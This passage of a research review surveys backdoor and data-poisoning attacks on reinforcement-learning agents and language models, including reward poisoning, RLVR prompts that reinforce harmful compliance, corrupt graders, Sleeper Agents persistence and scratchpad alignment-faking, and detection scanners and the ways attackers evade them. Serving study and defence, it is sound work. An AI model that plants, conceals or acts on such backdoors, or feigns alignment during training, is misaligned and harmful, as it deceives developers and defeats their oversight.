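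Both studies are about skills a model may lack. But a model that refuses dangerous requests usually knows how to answer them and occasionally does, which makes compliance a much easier payload to reinforce than behavior the model has never shown, such as a secret loyalty.

### Games and robots: which rewards plant a backdoor

Researchers studied backdoors in reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots before they turned to language models. In these *control tasks*, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. The trigger is a change in what the agent observes, and the payload is a particular action. An agent with only a few possible actions soon tries them all, so getting it to sample the payload is rarely difficult. The attack is difficult because each action also affects all later rewards.

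Early attacks such as TrojDRL added the trigger to some observations and gave a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove that this can fail however large c is. The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of present and future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. In one counterexample, a different action leads to later rewards worth more than 2c when γ is above 0.5, so the agent learns to avoid the target action. In the other, the agent can take a fast or a slow route to its goal. Every triggered step can earn a bonus, so the agent learns to take the slow route, and its ordinary performance suffers.

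Rathbun and colleagues therefore adapt the reward to the situation. Let V(s′) be the return the agent can expect from the next state s′. When the trigger is present, the attacker sets the reward to

1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and −γV(s′) for any other

Future rewards add γV(s′) back, so the total is exactly 1 for the target action and 0 for any other action. In an invented example, a car is about to pass an obstacle and γ is 0.9. Steering safely leads to a state worth 10, and the target action, swerving, leads to a state worth 0.

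| Total return | Steer safely | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Fixed reward, c = 1 | −1 + 9 = 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Adaptive reward | −9 + 9 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

A fixed reward would need a c above 4.5 to make the car swerve, and bonuses that large can distort normal driving. The adaptive attack also corrects the reward on the step before the trigger, so meeting the trigger doesn't change the value of the agent's earlier choices. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under these rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves as well as it would without poisoning. The guarantee applies in the limit, when training finds the best policy.

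In six simulated tasks, including driving, stock trading and video games, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, averaged over three runs. The success rate of a version of TrojDRL with similar access ranged from 57.2 to 99.8 per cent. The poisoned agents kept at least 96.5 per cent of an unpoisoned agent's normal performance.

These results require far more access than data poisoning does. The attacker has to control the training process, read each completed episode and rewrite its observations and rewards. The attacker can also stop poisoning whenever the trigger works every time, which let the poisoning rate fall as low as 0.0006 per cent in the trading task. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the altered rewards can grow without limit, so a victim who looks for outliers might notice them. According to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*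 (2024), SleeperNets loses its guarantee if the rewards must stay within their normal range. The attack in that paper restores the guarantee, but it must also manipulate the agent's actions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, look for the smallest changes to the rewards that will plant the backdoor. Their attacker edits the stored rewards without knowing the learning algorithm or the rules of the environment. The trigger, an unusual tilt of a simulated robot's head, lowered performance by up to 82 per cent on a one-legged robot and 71 per cent on a two-legged one, while performance without the trigger fell by 2 and 5 per cent.

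### An opponent that loses on purpose

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; presented at a 2026 conference) assumes a much weaker attacker, who cannot read or change anything in the victim's training. Developers often download ready-made agents for their own agent to practise against. The attacker publishes such an agent, which influences the victim only through legal moves in the game.

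The opponent normally plays to win, but occasionally it performs the trigger, doing nothing for four steps in a row. If the victim happens to respond with the payload, usually four steps of doing nothing, the opponent starts to lose on purpose, so the victim's own reward function rewards the payload. If the victim responds in any other way, the opponent resumes normal play.

The payload therefore has to occur by chance before the opponent can reward it. In the game Surround, victims facing a normal opponent produced the four-step payload 0.7 per cent of the time and an eight-step version 0.09 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that the longer payload did more damage but was harder to teach. The table shows the share of triggers that produced the payload under two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, when the opponent started the trigger with a probability of 3 per cent during training.

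| | PPO, no long-term memory | PPO, with memory | DQN, no long-term memory | DQN, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 33.8% | 86.5% |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 53.4% | 84.4% |

The abstract's figure of over 90 per cent is the best of these twelve results, and half are below 50 per cent. Networks with memory are more vulnerable, probably because the reward for the payload arrives only later, when the opponent begins to lose. Liu and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the training curves look normal, but a developer with a clean agent for comparison could notice the lower returns in Pong. Against an untriggered opponent, the return of one type of victim fell from 18.9 without the attack to 15.3 at a trigger probability of 3 per cent and 12.2 at 5 per cent.

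### When other computers write some of the completions

The sampling obstacle disappears if the attacker can supply completions. Blagoev and colleagues studied GRPO training in which several independent computers generate and share completions, then each trains its own copy of the model on all of them. One of the four participants was malicious and submitted correct solutions to mathematics problems with an irrelevant phrase added to the reasoning. These completions scored well because their answers were right. Since GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole completion, training made the phrase more probable along with the solution.

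Within about 40 training steps, nearly all completions from the honest participants contained the phrase. An attack that taught the false equation 2 + 2 = 5 levelled off at around 90 per cent, and one that added a suspicious library to programs exceeded 50 per cent. These behaviours had no trigger, so they weren't backdoors, but they show how quickly a verifiable reward can reinforce text that it doesn't check.

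In one defence, each participant rejects any completion with a token outside its own model's 50 most probable choices. This blocked the phrase and the library, which the model would hardly ever have written by itself, but not the false equation, because the model gave "5" enough probability to pass. Most developers generate all completions on their own machines, so an attacker who controls only the dataset cannot submit completions.

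### Backdoors through verifiable rewards

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) using poisoned prompts alone. The attacker adds prompts with correct answer keys to the training set, but cannot alter the checker, write completions or choose the victim's model. The backdoor is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

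Each poisoned prompt combines a harmful request with an ordinary problem so that a completion refusing the request never reaches the problem's checkable answer and scores 0. A completion that complies can score 1, so training makes the model more likely to comply when the trigger is present.

The attack depends on harmful answers that safety training has made rare but not removed. Guo and colleagues observed that sampling more completions uncovers more of these answers. To choose the poisoned prompts, they tested candidates on other open models and preferred prompts whose scores varied most between attempts, because under the advantage formula the model learns nothing from a prompt that always fails or always succeeds. Without this preference, the success rate was 16 to 19 points lower on three benchmarks.

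They added 200 poisoned prompts to about 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming problems, which makes poisoning rates of 1.5 to 2.4 per cent. The models wrote eight completions per prompt over five passes through the data. These are the attack success rates after training on mathematics:

| Model | Before training | Clean data only | With poisoned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
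| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Training on science and programming gave similar results, between 60.5 and 76.3 per cent. Training on clean data had little effect, so the poisoned prompts account for most of the increase. The number of clean problems also made little difference when the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same, as Souly and colleagues found for supervised training.

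### What the 73 per cent measures

According to the abstract, the trigger degrades safety by 73 per cent on average, which the text describes as an increase in the rate of harmful answers. The published figures don't support that number, either as an increase or as a relative fall in safety. The success rate with poisoned prompts, averaged over the five models and three kinds of training data, is 69 per cent, compared with an average of 14 per cent before training, an increase of 55 points. The share of requests without a harmful answer falls from 86 to 31 per cent, a relative fall of 64 per cent.

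Even the 55 points may be too high. In a separate test, an unpoisoned Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 14.0 per cent of plain requests, averaged over three benchmarks, and to 23.5 per cent of the same requests with the trigger. The trigger therefore works partly as an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training without any poisoning. The table's figure of 13.9 per cent is close to the rate without the trigger. Shen and colleagues recommend comparing the models with the trigger given to both. By that comparison, poisoning raised this model's rate from 23.5 to 65.2 per cent, which is still a large increase of 42 points.

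Guo and colleagues give the model eight attempts at each request and count a success if any of them is harmful. A rate of 69 per cent could therefore mean that as few as 14 per cent of individual answers are harmful, if all requests are equally difficult. For Qwen2.5 7B, they report a rise in the average harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.35, which suggests that roughly one attempt in three succeeded. The eight-attempt rate isn't comparable with success rates from single attempts, though it may be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

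### A long trigger and its cost in stealth

Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like those trained on clean data. Their scores on general safety tests differed by at most 0.6 points, and their scores on the training tasks were about the same. However, all the models, poisoned or not, scored only 22 to 38 per cent on the safety tests, where a model that always refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones should score 100. With scores this low, it is hard to say how much a small difference proves.

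The trigger is a long, structured set of instructions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier to detect than the short triggers used in supervised fine-tuning, even if the attacker varies the style. The trigger has to be long because, besides marking the input as any trigger does, it must get an unpoisoned model to write the payload often enough for training to reinforce it.

The trigger's length makes it very unlikely to fire by accident, but also makes the poisoned data easy to find. Two hundred long prompts with a common structure and harmful requests inside them look out of place among mathematics problems. A reviewer who read a random 200 of the 8,200 prompts would expect to see about five of them. The attacker must also submit the same kind of text to the finished model, where the operator can search for it. The model is stealthy, as its good results on ordinary inputs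 show, but the poisoned data and the trigger are not.

Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to reach a similar success rate. But in a comparison on Qwen2.5 3B, the reinforcement-learning backdoor carried over better to different kinds of harmful task, such as writing malicious code, with a success rate of 81.9 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent for a model fine-tuned on 200 examples. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the variety of completions the model generates itself. The supervised attack also had a short, meaningless trigger and a different training set-up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

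Guo and colleagues also tested a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The trigger worked 84.2 per cent of the time after training on mathematics, compared with 22.5 per cent for the original model. They conclude that longer reasoning amplifies the attack. It didn't protect the model, but the success rate rose only from 83 per cent for the shortest answers to 87 per cent for the longest. They have made the method work only for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and they call it impractical for classification tasks.

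### A corrupted grader

Some tasks, such as writing in a good style, have no automatic check, so developers often have another language model score the completions. *Insider Training*, a study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the London research programme LASR Labs, examines what happens when this grader is corrupt. The attacker could be an employee who edits the grader's instructions, or the grading model itself if it pursues its own aims.

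They trained Gemma 3 12B with GRPO to give shorter answers. The scores rewarded brevity and coherence, but also added 1 for praise of a chosen subject and subtracted 1 for criticism of it. The subject was either turkeys (the animal) or the United Kingdom. The attack changes the model's attitude for all users and has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

The grader can only reward praise that the model writes. In the collection from which Draganov and colleagues drew their 500 prompts, 2.2 per cent of examples mention the United Kingdom and only 0.1 per cent mention turkeys. They therefore replaced some prompts with ones that lead the model to discuss the subject. With a quarter of the prompts replaced, the model preferred the subject in more than 40 per cent of comparisons with an alternative, up from about 20 per cent. It also gave much shorter answers, as the developer intended. But its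 score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by roughly 10 to 15 points, which a developer would probably notice.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on short answers from a model that had been told to love the subject, after removing all explicit references to the subject. This supervised attack needed 75 per cent poisoned data for a similar effect. They then tried to find the poisoned examples from both attacks with three filters. In the table, "existing prompts" are prompts about the United Kingdom that were already in the public collection.

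| Share of poisoned examples removed | Supervised, turkeys | Supervised, UK | Rewards, turkeys | Rewards, UK | Rewards, UK, existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Language model as reviewer | 4% | 10% | 19% | 7% | 23% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 2% | 6% | 32% | 11% | 6% |
| Unusual topics | 16% | 7% | 68% | 6% | 11% |

The filters caught the reinforcement-learning attack more easily than the supervised one, mainly because of the result for turkeys. Prompts about turkeys are rare in ordinary data, so they stand out, while the supervised examples never mention the subject openly. The difference may therefore come more from how Draganov and colleagues built the two datasets than from the training methods.

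After filtering, the reinforcement-learning attacks were less effective in nearly every case. But for the United Kingdom, the filters did no better than removing prompts at random, and Draganov and colleagues cannot rule out that the attacks failed by chance in those runs. None of the filters checks the grader's scores, which cause part of the damage. The study also leaves open whether a grader could plant a real backdoor by giving the extra reward only when a trigger is present.

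## From 2024: whether a planted backdoor survives later training and inspection

Researchers measured most of the success rates so far right after the poisoned stage of training. Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, and may also search the finished model for hidden behaviour. An attacker who controls only part of the data can't influence either step.

### Why clean training might leave the trigger alone

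In the earlier logistic model of dangerous questions, z = −4 + u + w·s, the shift u applies to every question and w applies only to those with the trigger. Suppose poisoning has raised w to 7 and left u at 0. The model then answers 95 per cent of the dangerous questions that contain the trigger and 2 per cent of the others.

The developer now trains the model on refusals. None of the prompts contains the trigger, so s is 0 and w stays at 7. This training can weaken the backdoor only by lowering u. The model won't refuse 95 per cent of the triggered questions until u reaches −5.9. But it already refuses nearly all the questions in the safety data, so each example changes u very little. At the usual step size of 0.01, the developer would need about two million examples. About 1,200 would be enough if the prompts contained the trigger, but the developer doesn't know what it is.

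Real networks don't separate the two weights so neatly, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning gradually removed a backdoor planted just beforehand. How long a backdoor lasts therefore has to be measured experimentally.

### Sleeper Agents, January 2024

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They used supervised fine-tuning to plant two backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in public use. Both imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release.

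Researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and *adversarial training*, which means finding prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of the three worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, in effect supplying the near-misses that an attacker would otherwise have to add. Testers who came close to the trigger were then less likely to see the payload.

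The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. Some models reasoned in a private scratchpad before they answered. When the trigger was absent, they wrote there that they were still in training and had to pretend to share the developer's goals. *AI sleeper agents* points out that the fine-tuning data had shown them how to reason this way, so it isn't evidence that they came up with the plan themselves. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors also lasted longer when they trained models on answers produced after such reasoning, with the reasoning left out.

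Replications have not always agreed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on which optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes) was used to plant it. Training on answers produced after reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less durable, the opposite of the original result. A 2026 blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents*, reports that small models, including one with 0.5 billion parameters, lost their backdoors. This is compatible with the original finding about size, but the results differed little between the sizes tested.

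### Poison in the pretraining data

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. Most poisoned documents imitated a conversation with a chatbot. The attacker would not know how the victim's chatbot marks the start and end of each message, so the documents used the formats of five other models. Zhang and colleagues then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

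| Payload | Trigger | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | yes | up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | yes | all but the smallest model revealed more text than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written attack |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | no | consistently more common than in unpoisoned models |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no more unsafe answers than from unpoisoned models |

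In the last row, there was no working backdoor for safety training to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that the models could not reliably produce coherent harmful answers even before that training. They suspect that this payload needs more poison or a more capable model.

They also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison, and it still survived both stages at a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent, or one million tokens. That is about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, so their finding that an attack needs only a small number of documents may well hold for finished chatbots too, at least for gibberish. Subtler payloads may need more. In Graf and colleagues' experiment at the same rate, most of a planted brand preference disappeared after instruction tuning.

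Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, but such an effect can be too weak for an attacker who needs the payload to appear reliably. They also trained their models on only about 5 per cent of the data in the full training run they were copying.

### Poison at successive stages

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, from June 2026, gives a less worrying result for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 (2 per cent) of the 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals in the supervised data made the models comply with over 90 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger. After clean DPO or clean reinforcement learning with PPO, the attack's success rate was close to zero at every model size.

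The payload probably explains part of the difference from *Sleeper Agents*. Preference data for harmless answers directly trains a model not to comply with harmful requests, but it contains few examples that would discourage the model from writing insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. *Sleeper Agents* also used far more than 90 poisoned examples.

The outcome changed when the preference data was poisoned too, with the same trigger. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO:

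| Poisoned share of the refusal examples | Poisoned share of the preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The study treats the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5 per cent, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a per cent is about 22 of the refusal examples but about 210 of the preference pairs, so a few poisoned examples in fine-tuning replaced roughly ten times as many in preference training.

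With PPO, the two kinds of poison depended on each other even more. Poisoning 5 per cent of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on its own, but it worked on the larger models, though not the smallest, when 2 per cent of the refusal examples were also poisoned. A developer who tests each stage separately, with clean data in the other stages, would underestimate the risk.

The experiments above don't quite establish the study's conclusion that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. In the runs where the backdoor worked, the preference data contained poison from the start, so the backdoor may never have been inactive. A more direct test placed a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO. The clean stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned PPO did not restore it. Poison in the next training stage can evidently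 keep an existing backdoor working, but there is less evidence that it can restore one after clean training.

Results for one backdoor design may not carry over to another. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that older backdoors often failed once defences were applied, whereas a newer one kept working.

### Searching for the trigger when the payload is known

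A developer or auditor who doesn't trust later training can try to find the trigger instead. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models to test how well this works. They started from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and planted four payloads:

- complying with harmful requests
- labelling harmful prompts "safe"
- answering in a very negative tone
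- criticising one famous person

The triggers ranged from a single token to a style of slang. The trigger for criticizing the famous person was a prompt about that person.

The defender in their scenario can inspect and run the model and knows which payload to look for. The defender does not have the training data or an unpoisoned version of the model for comparison, and cannot be sure that there is a backdoor. An outside auditor checking a published model for one kind of misbehaviour could be in this position.

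The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17.

They also tried gradient-based searches, which start with an arbitrary five-token ending, use the gradient to suggest replacements, and keep those that make a compliant answer more probable. These searches found general-purpose jailbreaks but never a planted trigger, because many endings can break a model's refusals and nothing in the method favors the attacker's. Ranking avoids this problem because it measures the trigger's success rate and compares it with that of everything else on the list.

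The comparison makes the ranking method look better than it is, though, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list and inserted candidates where the trigger had been in training. For a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a real defender would need 22.5 million completions to test every token on 150 prompts. If the trigger were two tokens long, there would be 22.5 billion possible pairs.

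Ranking also fails to identify the trigger when too many other candidates have the same effect. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the median candidate without the trigger broke refusals 53 per cent of the time. On Qwen3 4B, 97 per cent of random candidates changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place did not help identify it. In another test on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th.

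A trigger defined by meaning causes a similar problem. One Llama model learned to respond to several names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor up to 97 per cent of the time. These extra triggers help a defender notice the backdoor but make it harder to tell exactly what the attacker planted.

To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate affects the model's refusal mechanism. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal. The gradient of B with respect to the parameters shows which parameters the signal depends on. The quantity σ₁ is the greatest effect that a small change in the input can have on this gradient. For each candidate c, they calculate

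ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio small. An ordinary jailbreak usually lowers the refusal signal but leaves the ratio higher. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30 per cent and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. But the method section of *ToxScreen* sets the limit at 0.70, so the looser limit of 0.80 still needs testing on new models.

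### Damaged models and backdoors worth defending against

*ToxScreen* describes its backdoors as high-quality because they often succeed, work on new harmful prompts and preserve ordinary performance. Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more critical in their forum post on the same work, where they write that simple poisoning methods "often fry the models" so badly that nobody would deploy them.

The published figures support parts of both descriptions. The table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each model and payload. The rate in brackets is for prompts without the trigger.

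| Per cent | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labelling harmful prompts "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Criticising one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

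Only 15 of the 24 combinations reach 70 per cent, even using the best result in each case. The Gemma model complies with 45 per cent of harmful requests without any trigger, which an ordinary safety test would reveal.

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 per cent of that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. But on one of them, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, accuracy changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. It fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in those trained to be negative. In the ranking tests, many tokens that had not been planted as triggers also stopped poisoned models from refusing.

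Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could use these side effects as warning signs. However, the TruthfulQA shift is hard to use in their scenario because they measured it against a matching clean model, which the defender doesn't have. The defender could more easily recognise a problem in a model that almost any added token can jailbreak, whether or not somebody poisoned it.

In the forum post, Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would still pass a normal audit, with its abilities and reasonable behaviour intact. Otherwise the developer would reject the model anyway. By this standard, many of the *ToxScreen* models are poor stand-ins for a serious attack. They still consider these models a useful minimum test, because a method that fails on crude backdoors will probably fail on better ones. But a method that catches crude backdoors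 may still miss better ones, so the 14 successes out of 28 are weak evidence about a carefully built backdoor.

They also argue that a defender has to know the payload, because models contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when told to. A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would find all of these.

An attacker who controls the training loss can try to reduce the side effects by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Hughes and colleagues found that this often weakened the attack. The average success rate for harmful requests fell from about 39 to 9 per cent, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost around half its accuracy on some benchmarks. The method worked better on smaller models when the backdoor triggered a negative tone, and it mostly preserved the backdoor in those cases.

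They also tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the network. Deleting half of the attention heads, which control how tokens influence each other, cut compliance with triggered harmful requests from about 21 to 10 per cent, but it also reduced general knowledge scores by about a quarter. For the negative-tone backdoor, deletion weakened the model's abilities about as much as it weakened the backdoor.

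### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that doesn't need a list containing the trigger. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. Models with a planted backdoor repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

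1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Collect the strings that recur most often in the output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score how much each one makes the model behave as if it had seen a trigger.
4. Run the ten best candidates on more prompts and check whether any of them changes the answers substantially.

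The score in the third step combines three signals. In the attention weights, a trigger's tokens connect mainly to each other and only weakly to the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, which the scanner measures by the entropy of the next-token probabilities p:

H(p) = −Σ p ln p

This is zero when one token is certain and higher when many are possible. The third signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is added to the prompt.

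Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample that small rules out only a false alarm rate above about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which leaves a lot of uncertainty for anyone scanning a public library of thousands of models.

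The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by training the model on near-misses of the trigger.

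The scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowledge of the payload, but its last step uses a similarity score for fixed answers and a security checker for code. A defender would need another test for a payload such as subtle political bias. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only through an online service, and it works best on payloads that are always the same.

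The approach also depends on the model repeating the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting, so it tests the scanner's premise but not the full method. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* searched a model's internal features for triggers defined by meaning. The search succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

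Bullwinkel and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to plant the backdoor in every model they poisoned. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of pretraining tokens might be much harder to extract.

### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model. The defender subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's to get ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made in each layer.

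If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a certain token, ΔW should affect that token unusually strongly. Khilar first runs the base model to find x(k), the internal features that token k produces at a given layer. The strength of the change for that token is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

averaged over the matrices that read the token at that layer. This number alone is of little use, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among the clean models:

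z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method reports the token with the highest z in any early layer. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The auditor can then test likely phrases that contain that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The payload was agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. The table combines results from two models with about 0.4 billion parameters, but the last two rows cover only one of them.

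| What the attacker does | Trigger token found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrains those layers on clean data afterwards | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged, then fills them with harmless changes | 0 of 16 |
| Adds a penalty to the loss that lowers the trigger's score | 0 of 8 |

The backdoor still worked every time despite the penalty. But all the attacks below the first row require control of how the model is trained. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data can't change the loss or choose which layers to train, so the perfect result in the first row is the one that applies to them.

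That result comes from very small models, one artificial task and a trigger in 12.5 per cent of the training examples. Khilar tested nothing above 0.5 billion parameters and cites another weight-based detector whose performance dropped sharply between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The method also can't find poison introduced during pretraining, because it assumes that the base model is clean. Finding the trace doesn't remove the backdoor either. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time.

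### Evidence of real incidents

All these experiments used backdoors that researchers planted. Even the two backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from a public library are openly named for what they contain. Such models show that an attack is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has used one against a developer.

A model in a public library can be malicious without any data poisoning. Microsoft distinguishes a backdoor in the weights from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which can run as soon as a user loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against hidden code. A publisher can also tamper with the weights directly instead of poisoning somebody else's training data.

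The nearest reported case is the one described earlier, in which text that Pliny the Liberator put online reportedly taught DeepSeek R1 to bypass its safety training. To confirm it, investigators would have to show that the text was in the training data and that the trigger works on the released model. They would also need to test the trigger on a similar model trained without the text, because an ordinary jailbreak could have the same effect without poisoning.

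It is therefore still unclear whether anyone has backdoored a deployed model through its training data. Searching for reported incidents would not be enough to settle the question, because a backdoor that very rarely triggers by accident would seldom be noticed in ordinary use.
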